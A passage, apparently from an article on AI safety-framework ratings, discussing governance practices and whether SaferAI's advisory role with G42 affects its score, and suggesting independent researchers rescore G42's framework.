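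Governance is also where a rater's advice could help most. Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries already have well-established governance practices, so a company can adopt many of them by describing roles, committees and reporting lines in its framework. Advice from people who know the criteria makes it easier to choose which practices to include. Nothing suggests that SaferAI's researchers scored G42 generously, and they disclosed their role. But neither FLI nor the transparency index rates G42, so there is no other scorecard to compare with SaferAI's. The simplest check would be for researchers who did not advise G42 to rescore its framework using SaferAI's published criteria.
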